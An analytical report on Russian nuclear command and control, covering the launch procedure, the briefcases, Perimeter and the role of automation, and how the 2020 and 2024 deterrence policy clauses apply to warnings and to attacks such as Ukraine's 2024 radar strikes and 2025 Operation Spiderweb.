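# Russian Military Doctrine and Official Statements on Automating Nuclear Command

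## How a Russian nuclear launch order is given

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and to send the order to the forces that hold them. Russia's government has published the conditions under which it might use such weapons, most recently in a policy document of November 2024. It has not published how much it automates detecting an attack, transmitting the order, or launching if the leadership is dead. Outsiders have pieced together what they know from retired officers, a few Soviet documents and scattered official remarks.

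*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia had a stockpile of about 4,400 warheads in March 2026, about 1,796 of them on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. The missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes. The procedure for ordering a launch therefore has to be fast, but it also has to prevent launches by mistake or without authority.

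*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest recent public description of the launch procedure. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, mainly reconstructs the Soviet version. He allows that today's may differ in some respects, but thinks the basic operations are the same because the considerations that shaped them have not changed. Any account of the present system relies to some degree on that inference.

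### The alarm

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the launch of a ballistic missile, and radars along Russia's periphery track it later in flight. Computers process the data and grade the threat, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019; "NC3" stands for nuclear command, control and communications) reports that a warning moves automatically from one threat level to the next. The operator on duty reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error and should go no further.

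Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who once served in the Soviet Air Force, also explains why the operator's role is so small. The designers of the first satellite system planned a visual channel that would let an operator judge the picture from space, but later removed it. They reasoned that highly qualified specialists write and test the algorithm, whereas the operator has less training and is subject to emotion. Ryabikhin is more cautious, pointing out that no algorithm can account for every natural event, provocation or human mistake, and that the process cannot work without people.

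The alarm passes from the early-warning command centre through the air defence command post to the central command post of the General Staff, the body that runs military operations. It is unclear whether a person has to approve it on the way. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes a probable rule under which duty officers confirm an alarm from the satellites, but the signal may go to the leadership without confirmation if the signs of attack exceed a certain minimum. If that is right, a larger apparent attack gets less human checking before the leadership hears of it.

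The best-known false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983, when an algorithm misread difficult lighting conditions and reported several missiles launched from the United States. The alarm apparently travelled automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the satellite image, which duty officers could still do at the time. He saw no missiles and followed the alarm with his own assessment that it was false. A similar false alarm occurred in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show it to a visiting party official. The simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, and an army command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. Podvig considers the danger in 1983 somewhat exaggerated because he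 finds no sign that the General Staff was preparing to act.

### The conference and the briefcase

Once officers at the General Staff have validated an alarm, one of them calls the political and military leadership into a conference over a secure network, Kavkaz. Kavkaz is part of a larger network, Kazbek, which connects everyone who takes part in commanding the strategic nuclear forces. The Cheget, or "nuclear briefcase", is a portable terminal on Kazbek. President Vladimir Putin has one, and analysts believe Defence Minister Andrey Belousov and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, have the other two.

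The Cheget is a communication device that sends a coded authorization to command posts; it does not fire anything itself. In 2019 the Russian television channel Zvezda showed what it presented as one of the briefcases, with a white "launch" button and a red "cancel" button (BusinessLIVE, 2022). Separate terminals, called Krokus, show senior officers the estimated size of the attack and where the warheads will probably land. At this step people make the decisions, but they base them on what the machines display, and in a surprise attack they have only a few minutes.

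Published accounts differ on how many of the three people have to agree. According to Ryabikhin, permission takes effect when codes arrive from at least two terminals. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks attributes the same rule to most reporting and adds that one of the two terminals must be the president's. Kristensen and colleagues likewise write that either the minister or the chief of staff must co-sign Putin's order. In Russian Life's (2025) account, both of them confirm it. Korda (2020), in *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, doubts that the extra briefcases amount to a veto. Korda reasons that only the president has the legal authority to decide, so the other two men more likely serve as links, though perhaps necessary ones, that pass the order down. By contrast, an older Federation of American Scientists page, *Strategic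 Command and Control*, states that the General Staff holds the codes and can launch with or without political permission.

The coup of August 1991 is the only time outsiders have seen the arrangement fail. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates testimony published by Russian prosecutors. At 16:32 on 18 August, the plotters cut almost all communications for the officers guarding Mikhail Gorbachev's briefcase at his holiday residence in Crimea. The next day the officers flew to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory had been erased. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the responsible General Staff division, testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disables the whole command system. Yet Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission overseeing the Soviet arms industry, maintained that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president.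 Both could be right if Boldyrev meant the ordinary route and Maslyukov a reserve one, but this is a guess.

Podvig says there is no reliable information about who has to be on the call, but that the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. That seems the safest reading for Russia too, though requiring a second person's approval offers little protection if that person will approve any order he receives. Stanford FSI's *The World's Most Dangerous Man* describes a president who monopolizes meaningful authority, and who in February 2022 ordered his defence minister and chief of staff, on national television, to put the deterrence forces on a special footing.

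### The preliminary command

In peacetime, the equipment that would carry a launch order physically cannot transmit one. The leadership must first issue a preliminary command, which connects the parts of the network so that a launch order and its codes can pass through. Podvig stresses that the threshold for issuing this command is not prohibitively high, because it does not launch anything. Leaders who are unsure whether an alarm is real can issue it and keep waiting. In a severe crisis, they could also issue it before any alarm.

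The preliminary command also authorizes at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order itself if certain conditions hold. A president who sends it to gain time also arranges for retaliation in case he dies. This effect matters more for the question of automation, because any later launch without human involvement depends on a person having sent the command.

The term "preliminary command" can mislead because Valery Yarynich, a retired missile officer whose 2003 book on nuclear command underlies many Western accounts, used it for an order that only raises the alert level. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent such an order to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. One division obeyed it, and the rest recognized the mistake. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) calls this an erroneous preliminary command, but it was an alert order, and nobody in the leadership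 had authorized a launch.

### The launch order

Under the Soviet procedure, the General Staff then waited for proof, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leadership would decide whether to launch only after that. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single explosion, which they could have taken for an accident. Whether Russia would still wait that long is disputed.

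The 2001 chapter describes an automatic safeguard in the command system, which would not transmit a launch order unless the early-warning system had first produced a "missile attack" signal. If Russia struck first, there would be no such signal, so staff at the central command post would have to create one by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister.

The launch order carries a code that proves it genuine, a code for the chosen plan of attack and the codes that release the weapons. It goes down the chain of command and, at the same time, over many backup channels. Crews in missile regiments, submarines and bombers carry it out, but Perimeter, the Soviet-built backup that broadcasts the order from missiles in flight, can launch surviving silo missiles without any action by their crews. Ryabikhin also describes newer equipment that can send combat orders directly to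 the launchers, and it is unclear what the crew still has to do when an order arrives that way.

The 2001 chapter lists three conditions under which a reserve command post can issue the order if the leaders are dead or cut off. The equipment must confirm the loss of contact with the president, sensors must record nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and the president must have given authorization beforehand. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at that post would have.

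### Four terms

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. For example, if radars report two hundred missiles over the Arctic and the president orders a launch while they are still in flight, he is acting on sensor data alone and will have started the war if the data are wrong.

Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the attack and launching with whatever survives. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but estimated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards an intermediate option, launch from under attack, in which it would launch its missiles after the first explosions confirmed the attack, while other warheads were still arriving.

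A decapitating strike aims to destroy a country's leadership and command posts before they can order retaliation. An example would be a salvo that hit the Kremlin and the General Staff's command post during the conference call. Such a strike is the obvious move against a state that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating, since that state's surviving missiles are useless if nobody is left to order their launch.

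Pre-delegation is launch authority that a leader gives subordinates in advance, for use under stated conditions. For example, a president might tell the officers of a reserve post to launch if they lose contact with him and detect nuclear explosions. In devolution, by contrast, launch authority passes down to someone else when something happens to the leader, according to War on the Rocks. If Russia's president is incapacitated, the prime minister takes over his duties, but Korda notes that the prime minister appears to have no Cheget.

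Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, describe two conflicting aims behind all these choices. Governments want to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches, but they also want to be certain they can launch, even after a surprise attack. Pre-delegating launch authority or automating part of the process helps ensure that they can launch, but increases the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

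### Automation and artificial intelligence

Public discussion of the subject tends to run together three quite different uses of machines.

Automated communications transmit a decision that a person has already made. For example, a highly automated network can deliver the president's order to a silo in seconds, with no officer copying it out along the way. The concerns are that an order could be forged or garbled, and that the system would lose intermediate officers who might notice something wrong, as most of them did in the 1970s.

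Software that assesses warning data strongly influences the launch decision, even though it launches nothing itself. It determines whether leaders are alerted, how large they believe the attack is and how much time they think they have to respond. A president with full authority over the launch could therefore still order one because of a software error.

A fully automatic launch system would send the order once preset conditions were met, without any further human decision. Most people imagine this kind of system when they hear of Perimeter, popularly known as the "Dead Hand".

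None of these needs artificial intelligence in the modern sense of programs that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by engineers. The three conditions for a launch by a reserve post are simple. Seismic sensors, a radio receiver and some basic logic could test for explosions and lost contact, and a switch could record the president's authorization. Perimeter entered service in 1986, according to the Russian defence ministry's website, long before the current technology existed. Ryabikhin repeats a claim that artificial intelligence software forms its core, but he calls it unconfirmed. Even if someone involved used the phrase, it could hardly have meant large trained models in a system that old.

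Podvig argues that the automation to worry about comes early in the sequence, in assessing early-warning data and issuing the preliminary command. He adds that people formally in charge may be no safeguard if they follow a procedure mechanically. His argument about the sequence is persuasive, because a false alarm does its damage at the start. It does not settle how much of the assessment Russia has since given to newer software, and there is little public evidence on that question.

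### The evidence and its limits

- Policy documents and leaders' statements set out when Russia might use nuclear weapons. Officials write them partly to impress adversaries, and they leave out the workings of the command system.
- Insiders' accounts describe procedures and equipment, but mostly those of the Soviet period, and secrecy limits what their authors may disclose. The 2001 chapter concedes that there is "almost no information" about the system and relies on a handful of works, so later accounts that agree with one another may share a single origin.
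- Soviet archival documents are few. Some record proposals that the leadership never adopted.
- Satellite images and construction records can establish that a bunker exists and that somebody has enlarged it. The rules its operators follow, and the software they use, stay out of sight.
- Articles in Russian military journals reveal what officers and engineers propose, and only rarely what the forces have installed.
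- Public threats and television footage reach outsiders because someone in Russia wanted them to.
- Diplomatic statements and votes put a government's position on record, but no treaty lets foreign inspectors check who or what issues a launch order.

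## The published deterrence policy on attacks against command systems

Russia's deterrence policy is a document of a few pages in which the president sets out what Russia wants its nuclear weapons to prevent and when it might use them. Paragraph 19 lists the conditions for use. One of them, 19(c), covers enemy action against the sites Russia needs in order to retaliate. This is the closest the policy comes to addressing nuclear command.

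### Legal standing and history

President Putin approved the first public version of Russia's nuclear deterrence policy on 2 June 2020. He replaced it on 19 November 2024 by a decree that took effect on signature (Kremlin, 2024). The official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Paragraph 1 describes the policy as a strategic planning document that reflects official views, and paragraph 7 makes it binding on all federal bodies and other organizations involved in nuclear deterrence.

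Stefanovich (2020), in *Russia’s Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, explains that Russian agencies regularly prepare and update documents of this type, for civilian matters too, and base procurement plans, legislation and other bureaucratic work on them. They are not manuals for fighting a war. The Military Doctrine of 2014, which covers the armed forces as a whole, ranks above the deterrence policy in law, according to Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly*, which cites Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov. In November 2024 the Doctrine still contained older, narrower conditions for nuclear use.

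The president issues the policy by decree and can change it the same way, so it binds his subordinates more firmly than it binds him. Alexey Stepanov, a Russian specialist whose comments on the 2020 text appear in a collection by Bogdanov, Topychkanov and colleagues, expects that in a real emergency the leadership would base its decisions on the data it had rather than on the doctrine.

Russia had such a policy before 2020 but kept it secret. Dmitry Medvedev, then president, approved a document with almost the same title in February 2010, on the same day as that year's military doctrine. Cynthia Roberts writes in War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Policy* that the 2010 document reportedly referred to pre-emption (a first strike to forestall an expected attack), which the published doctrines did not mention. Roberts adds that outsiders do not know whether the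 2020 text also has a secret counterpart.

A new edition of the policy was due in 2020, but the Kremlin's decision to publish it was a surprise. *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020) compares the policy's four conditions for nuclear use with the military doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014. Two of the conditions, reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies and 19(c), appear in none of those doctrines. Officials had hinted at both beforehand, so 19(c) may well predate its publication.

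### The wording of paragraph 19(c)

The clause covers an adversary's *vozdeystviye* on state or military facilities so important that disabling them will wreck the response of Russia's nuclear forces. *Vozdeystviye* is a broad noun that can mean acting on something or the resulting effect.

Clause 19(c) is word for word the same in the Russian texts of 2020 and 2024. The 2020 original is the Kremlin's *Об Основах государственной политики Российской Федерации в области ядерного сдерживания* (2020). The 2024 Russian text accompanies the English translation in *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute, a research group at the United States Naval War College. Checking whether the clause changed requires the Russian texts because the English versions differ a good deal. These include an informal translation of the 2020 text, *Foundations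 of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), by the American research organization CNA.

| Version | What the adversary does | What it does it to | Result of losing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian original, 2020 and 2024 | *vozdeystviye* | *obyekty* (facilities or objects) | "will lead to" a breakdown of the response |
| English version quoted by Bugos, 2020 | "attack" | "sites" | "would undermine" the response |
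| CNA, 2020 | "actions affecting" | "objects" | "could lead to" its disruption |
| Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024 | "actions" that affect | "infrastructure" | "would disrupt" the response |
| Russia Maritime Studies Institute, 2024 | "strike" | "sites" | "would undermine" the response |

The "attack" of 2020 and the ministry's "actions" of 2024 are different translations of the same wording, so the change does not show that Russia widened the clause to cover milder forms of interference.

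The provisions around 19(c) changed. Condition (b) now also covers the use of weapons of mass destruction against Russian forces abroad. Condition (d), on conventional aggression, used to require a threat to the very existence of the state, and now requires a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. A new condition (e) covers mass launches of aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. The addition most relevant to 19(c) is paragraph 11, under which Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. The acts 19(c) covers stayed the same, but Russia now has a published basis for holding more countries responsible for them.

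### How far the clause reaches

The argument that 19(c) covers cyber operations starts with its wording. The drafters used *udar*, an ordinary Russian word for a strike, in paragraph 14 of the 2020 text, in a phrase about warning of a nuclear missile strike, but chose a broader noun for 19(c). Stefanovich takes the clause to mean any interference that would undermine Russia's ability to retaliate, and reports a wide consensus among Russian experts that this includes cyber threats. Two other contributors to the collection by Bogdanov and colleagues agree. Natalia Romashkina sees the clause as addressing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Vitaly Kabernik thinks its purpose is to legitimize a response to sabotage, in cyberspace as well as on the ground.

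In *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (2020), Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian Foreign Ministry official, reads the condition more narrowly, as a conventional strike on nuclear forces and command systems. He connects it with a scenario, popular in Russia but in his view far-fetched, in which American conventional precision weapons destroy missile launchers and command centres. He is probably right about what worried the planners most, but that does not exclude other kinds of attack, and the wording alone better supports the broader reading.

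The second half of the clause restricts it to facilities whose loss would wreck retaliation. In the Russian sentence, this restriction applies to the facility, not to the damage. Read literally, the clause would cover a missile that landed in the car park of an indispensable command post, even if the post kept working, but not the complete destruction of a radar that Russia could do without. A reading based on the clause's purpose would instead depend on whether the particular attack had endangered retaliation. The two readings give different answers in several cases.

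A missile strike on a command post is the clearest case. Stefanovich lists military and civilian command posts first among the sites that Russian experts commonly understand as critical, followed by the control system and infrastructure of the nuclear forces and the early-warning system. Roberts thinks the clause likely covers an attempted decapitating strike too. But Russia has reserve command posts and Perimeter so that losing one post does not prevent retaliation. The better these backups work, the fewer individual sites meet the condition, read strictly.

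Whether a drone strike on a warning radar would disrupt Russia's nuclear response depends on which response Russia has in mind. Launch on warning needs the radars, and losing several of them could make it impossible. Retaliation after riding out an attack depends much less on them, because by then the warheads have landed.

A cyberattack that shut down the network carrying the launch order would easily fit the clause. Malicious code that only copied information from the network would not obviously fit, since it disables nothing. But Stefanovich points out that spies and attackers use nearly identical tools, so the officers who found such code might be unable to tell what it was for or who had put it there. Stepanov finds the clause as a whole unclear about what kind of attack it means, how Russia would establish who was responsible, and whether it protects all nuclear forces or only the strategic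 ones.

**Interference with satellites.** An early-warning satellite could count as one of the policy's "sites", because the Russian word *obyekt* can mean an object as well as a place. The 2024 text also adds anti-satellite weapons to the dangers in paragraph 15, but that paragraph lists developments Russia wants to deter, not conditions for using nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether jamming or deceiving a satellite would meet the condition for nuclear use. Either is certainly a form of *vozdeystviye*, but a satellite that transmits false data is still working.

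Russia is not the only country to make this kind of threat. Stefanovich notes similar wording in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which counted attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems among significant non-nuclear strategic attacks.

Meeting the condition does not commit Russia to using nuclear weapons. The opening line of paragraph 19 refers to conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and the Russian text is just as permissive. Sokov overstates the policy when he describes the list as conditions under which Russia will almost definitely use nuclear weapons.

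### Radars in 2024 and bombers in 2025

Ukraine has twice attacked parts of Russia's strategic forces in ways that raised the question of whether 19(c) applied. The clause's wording was the same both times.

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations. Satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). Images of the station at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, showed signs of fire around the station but no damage to the radar. A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calculated that the Armavir radar could observe only a narrow part of the war zone and that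 the Orsk radar was too far away to be of use there.

*The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton 2024) described the radar strikes as exactly the circumstance that Russian doctrine provides for. Acton nonetheless advised taking the threat "seriously rather than literally", because he thought nuclear use would have been disproportionate and therefore unlikely. He thought Russia might instead step up its threats or raise the alert level of its forces to deter further attacks. He also judged that the system had enough redundancy that the strikes did little harm to its performance. That weakens the claim that they met the doctrine's condition, although a few more successful strikes on other radars might have met it.

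The official reaction was slow and mostly aimed at Washington. On 25 May Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, became the first official to acknowledge the strikes and speculated that the United States might have directed them. On 3 June Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and called the United States irresponsible for failing to prevent the strikes.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. The operation, known as Spiderweb, hit four bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites analysts at the defence publisher Jane's who confirmed that at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged. Several were Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and which Russia had been using to fire conventional ones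 at Ukraine.

Analysts disagreed about whether this met the condition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* quotes 19(c) and concludes that it did. Podvig, in an interview summarized in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), argues that it did not, because the attack left Russia's ability to retaliate intact. Missiles on land and on submarines are the basis of that ability, and bombers play "at best a supporting role".

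Podvig's argument is more convincing. CSIS's own figures assign only 586 of an estimated 2,832 strategic warheads to bombers, so losing some of those aircraft, or even a whole base, seems unlikely to wreck the response. The clause applies more plausibly to the radars than to the bombers. However, according to Ukrainian assessments cited in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, the damaged planes included some used for nuclear command and control. If so, the operation came closer to the subject of 19(c) than the bomber losses alone would suggest.

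Moscow's public statements were restrained. On 4 June Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to help stop further escalation. The next day, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that Russia would respond when and how its military thought necessary, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Kremlin reveals rf response to strikes on airplanes*. On 11 June Ryabkov said that Russia's nuclear deterrent "has not suffered significant damage", as quoted in Fratsyvir's *Russia’s nuclear deterrent against US not 'significantly' affected by Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb*. He was practically denying that the attack met the condition, but he had good reason to play down an embarrassing loss, so his remark is weak evidence of how the government interprets the clause.

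One explanation for the restraint, from a 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary, is that Russian nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States and at preventing a global war, and that attacks like these in a local conventional war will not provoke nuclear use. CSIS finds that Moscow has reacted mildly when Ukraine used its own drones and more forcefully when it perceived Western support. For example, after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Russia attacked Ukraine with a new intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead.

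The doctrine may itself have been a restraint. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, recalls that Russia's nuclear rhetoric at the start of the 2022 invasion met almost universal disapproval. Officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and cited instead the published conditions for their use.

Medvedev, now deputy chairman of the Security Council, returned to the question in a law journal on 23 November 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, analysed his article, and a Ukrainian news site summarized the analysis in *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026). Medvedev argued that the doctrine gives Russia a right, and in some cases a duty, to use every means it has, including nuclear weapons. The duty is his addition, as paragraph 19 contains none. Even on his account, nuclear use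 does not automatically follow when a condition is met. He wrote that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which the doctrine permits it, but that Russia had so far seen no direct need for it.

None of this settles how broad 19(c) is, because outside observers can't tell whether Russia thought the condition was unmet or thought it was met and chose not to respond. Neither operation targeted the command posts from which Russia would order retaliation.

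### Who decides

Under paragraph 20, the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. The same sentence appears in the 2020 text as paragraph 18, and Russian diplomats have since cited the provision in debates about human control. The provision does not cover the other two holders of nuclear briefcases, a successor, or whether the president can decide in advance and attach conditions.

The new paragraph 16(g) makes centralized command of nuclear weapons use, including weapons located outside Russia, a principle of deterrence. The 2020 list had only a more general principle of central control over the agencies involved, which the current text keeps as 16(d). In a collection of Russian expert comments by Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues, Stefanovich mentions the emphasis on keeping control of weapons abroad together with the nuclear umbrella over Belarus. The likeliest purpose of 16(g)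 is to make clear that a host country gets no authority over the weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with wide pre-delegation to field commanders. But it has little bearing on automation, since an automatic system run from a single bunker would be as centralized as a president giving the order personally.

Neither version mentions Perimeter, automation or artificial intelligence. The only unmanned systems they mention are a potential adversary's drones. The omission proves little, because the policy does not describe any command equipment, including the briefcases and the network that connects them.

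Kabernik nevertheless found an indirect reference to "Dead Hand" systems in the 2020 text, which defined the aim of deterrence as making an adversary understand that retaliation is inevitable (now paragraph 12). In his view, this sentence legitimizes developing such systems, and he mentions in passing that Russia already deploys systems that automate a retaliatory strike. His reading is possible, but submarines and mobile missiles also help make retaliation inevitable, so the sentence would make equal sense if Perimeter did not exist.

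If "the president" in paragraph 20 means the office, an acting president could order a launch after the president's death without conflicting with the paragraph. It is less clear whether the paragraph allows a reserve command post to issue the order when nobody holding the office is alive or in contact. The command post would act under the three conditions described earlier, one of which is the president's prior authorization.

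One can argue that the president has then already decided, and that the post only carries out the decision. Paragraph 21 gives this some support, because it allows the president to inform other states that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, that he has decided to use them, or that Russia has used them. It thus treats the decision and the use as separate events, with time in between, and nothing in the text requires the president to still be alive when the weapons are used.

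A president can send a preliminary command merely to gain time, so sending it may not amount to a decision to use nuclear weapons. If he dies ten minutes later, the person or system that judges that the remaining conditions are met makes the choice he put off. In that case, the wording permits the legal fiction that the president made the decision.

Paragraph 20 is compatible with a good deal of automation as long as a president has authorized it at some point. A system that could launch without that authorization would breach the paragraph. Paragraph 7 makes the policy binding on the Defence Ministry, which would have to operate such a system.

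## Warning of attack as a ground for nuclear use, 2020 and 2024

Two of the conditions in paragraph 19 allow Russia to use nuclear weapons based only on information about an attack, before it has done any damage. Paragraph 19(a) covers reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. Paragraph 19(e), which Putin added in 2024, covers reliable data on a massive launch or take-off of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic vehicles, and their crossing of the Russian border. The table follows the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text.

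| | 19(a) | 19(e) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | June 2020, unchanged in 2024 | November 2024 |
| Weapons | Ballistic missiles | Strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles |
| Scale | None stated | "Massive" |
| Event | Launch | Launch or take-off, and crossing of the border |
| Territory | Russia and its allies | Russia |
| Nuclear or conventional payload | Not stated | Not stated |

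The new condition, 19(e), fills a gap that Sokov noticed in 2020. He asked why the policy mentioned only ballistic missiles, when the Soviet Union would also have treated a massive launch of cruise missiles as a trigger. Unlike 19(a), which covers ballistic missile launches against Russia or its allies, 19(e) does not cover allies. A mass air raid on Belarus would have to qualify under another condition, such as 19(d) on conventional aggression.

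### From the preview to the decree

On 1 September 2024 Ryabkov announced that Russia would revise the policy in light of recent conflicts, according to Kyiv Independent's *Putin suggests changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine*. Putin presented the main changes on 25 September, at a meeting of the Security Council's standing conference on nuclear deterrence. TASS reported that the conference normally meets out of public view, but this time Putin spoke publicly. Janes counted nine key officials at the meeting, including the defence minister and the heads of the state nuclear and space corporations. Putin called the meeting a regular, semi-annual event, but Peskov told TASS that the conference had not met for more than a year. The Kremlin may therefore have convened it partly for its public effect.

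Putin attributed the changes to a year of analysis by specialists from several ministries (Liang and Mutalov, 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). Outsiders also offered advice. In *From Restraining to Deterring*, Trenin, Avakyants and Karaganov (2024) published a version of a report that their institute at Moscow's Higher School of Economics had produced to help with the update. According to Podvig, Karaganov was one of the most vocal Russian advocates of using nuclear weapons against a NATO country. The decree does not go that far, and it is unclear how much of the report its drafters used.

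In the preview, Putin said that Russia "will consider such a possibility", meaning nuclear use, when it receives reliable information about a massive launch and a border crossing, as quoted in ABC News' *Putin lowers threshold of nuclear response as he issues new warnings*. Liang and Mutalov took this as a broadening of the existing condition on ballistic missiles, but the decree of 19 November left that condition unchanged and put the new one in a separate clause. The requirements of a massive launch and a border crossing therefore do not apply to ballistic missiles.

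The decree came less than two days after media reports that the United States had agreed to let Ukraine fire ATACMS, an American short-range ballistic missile, at forces in Russia's Kursk region, according to PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024). Ukraine used the missiles against a target in the Bryansk region on the day of the decree. Podvig, one of the experts whose reactions Russia Matters collected, thought that the changes had been in preparation for some time but that Moscow had chosen the date to signal disapproval. Putin had announced the new clause eight weeks earlier, so the American decision cannot explain it. But Ukraine was already asking for permission in September, so the clause may well have been part of Russia's effort to prevent the United States from granting it.

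### One ballistic missile of unknown payload

Under paragraph 19(a), a single ballistic missile that Russia's early-warning system detects on its way to Russia might be grounds for nuclear use, even if nobody knows what it carries. The paragraph refers to "missiles" in the plural but sets no minimum number. The drafters required a massive launch in 19(e) but not in 19(a), which suggests that a small one could be enough. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, likewise find that the 2020 policy specifically emphasizes any ballistic missile launch against Russia.

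The data must also be reliable. The adjective in the Russian original, as printed by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute, is *dostovernaya*, meaning trustworthy or authentic. Sokov asked what kind of warning would count as reliable and how the leadership would guard against a mistaken one, given past false alarms. The 2024 revision left these questions open. In *Decoding Russia's Official Nuclear Deterrence Paper*, Trenin (2020) writes that the clause can mean that the president may order a launch once he is satisfied that the warning signal is authentic. On that reading, somebody has to make a judgment, but the policy gives no standard for it. For example, it does not require the satellites and the radars to agree, or a duty officer to confirm the alarm, so a false alarm that everyone believed would meet the condition.

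In August 2020, Major General Andrei Sterlin and Colonel Alexander Khryapin of the General Staff argued in the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that Russia cannot determine whether an incoming ballistic missile has a nuclear or a conventional warhead. "Any attacking missile will be perceived as carrying a nuclear warhead," they wrote, as translated in Air Force Times' *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (2020). Their article was a warning to the United States, which was developing long-range conventional missiles.

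Sterlin and Khryapin also wrote that information about the launch would go automatically to the political and military leadership, which would determine the scope of the nuclear response as the situation developed. The warning would therefore be delivered automatically, but humans would still decide on the response. However, the officers describe leaders deciding how large the response should be and do not mention the option of not responding. The decree leaves that option open, since its conditions only make nuclear use possible, and a newspaper article cannot override it. Still, the two officers work on these matters in the General Staff and presumably had approval to publish such a warning, so their article is the closest thing to an official interpretation of the clause.

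Ukraine's use of ATACMS is a partial test of how literally Russia takes 19(a). Ukraine fired these ballistic missiles at Russian territory, and the clause has no exception for short-range or conventional missiles. Yet when a reporter asked Peskov on 19 November whether such an attack could lead to a nuclear response, he said that it could, but cited the provision on critical threats to sovereignty and territorial integrity, as Russia Matters notes. PISM argues that the strikes only appeared to cross the threshold, because Russian thinking about ballistic missile launches had for years concerned a major attack on the nuclear arsenal and the leadership. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the payload was not in doubt, and the case is therefore little evidence of what Russia would do if a single missile came from an American submarine.

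### A mass take-off outside the border

Paragraph 19(e) requires both a massive launch and a border crossing, so it excludes ordinary air operations, even those that look alarming on radar. It would not apply, for example, if several hundred NATO aircraft took off and flew along the Russian border without crossing it. Large exercises near Russia's borders appear only in paragraph 15, among the dangers to be deterred.

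The border-crossing requirement gives less protection once the aircraft release weapons. Bombers can fire cruise missiles from far outside Russian airspace, and those missiles would satisfy the clause when they crossed the border. The clause doesn't specify how many must cross. If two hundred cruise missiles are in the air and three have entered Russia, a strict reader would wait for more to cross, but a nervous one would consider the condition met.

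The location of the border is also uncertain. Russia claims Ukrainian regions that most of the world regards as occupied, and Ukrainian aircraft and drones enter their airspace constantly. Under Russia's definition of the border, the clause could apply to a large Ukrainian air operation entirely within Ukraine's internationally recognized territory. PISM notes that in practice Russia has not treated attacks on the claimed regions as grounds for nuclear use, even when Ukraine used Western missiles.

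On a literal reading, 19(e) did not cover the drones that Ukraine launched from trucks inside Russia in June 2025, regardless of their number, because they never crossed the border in flight.

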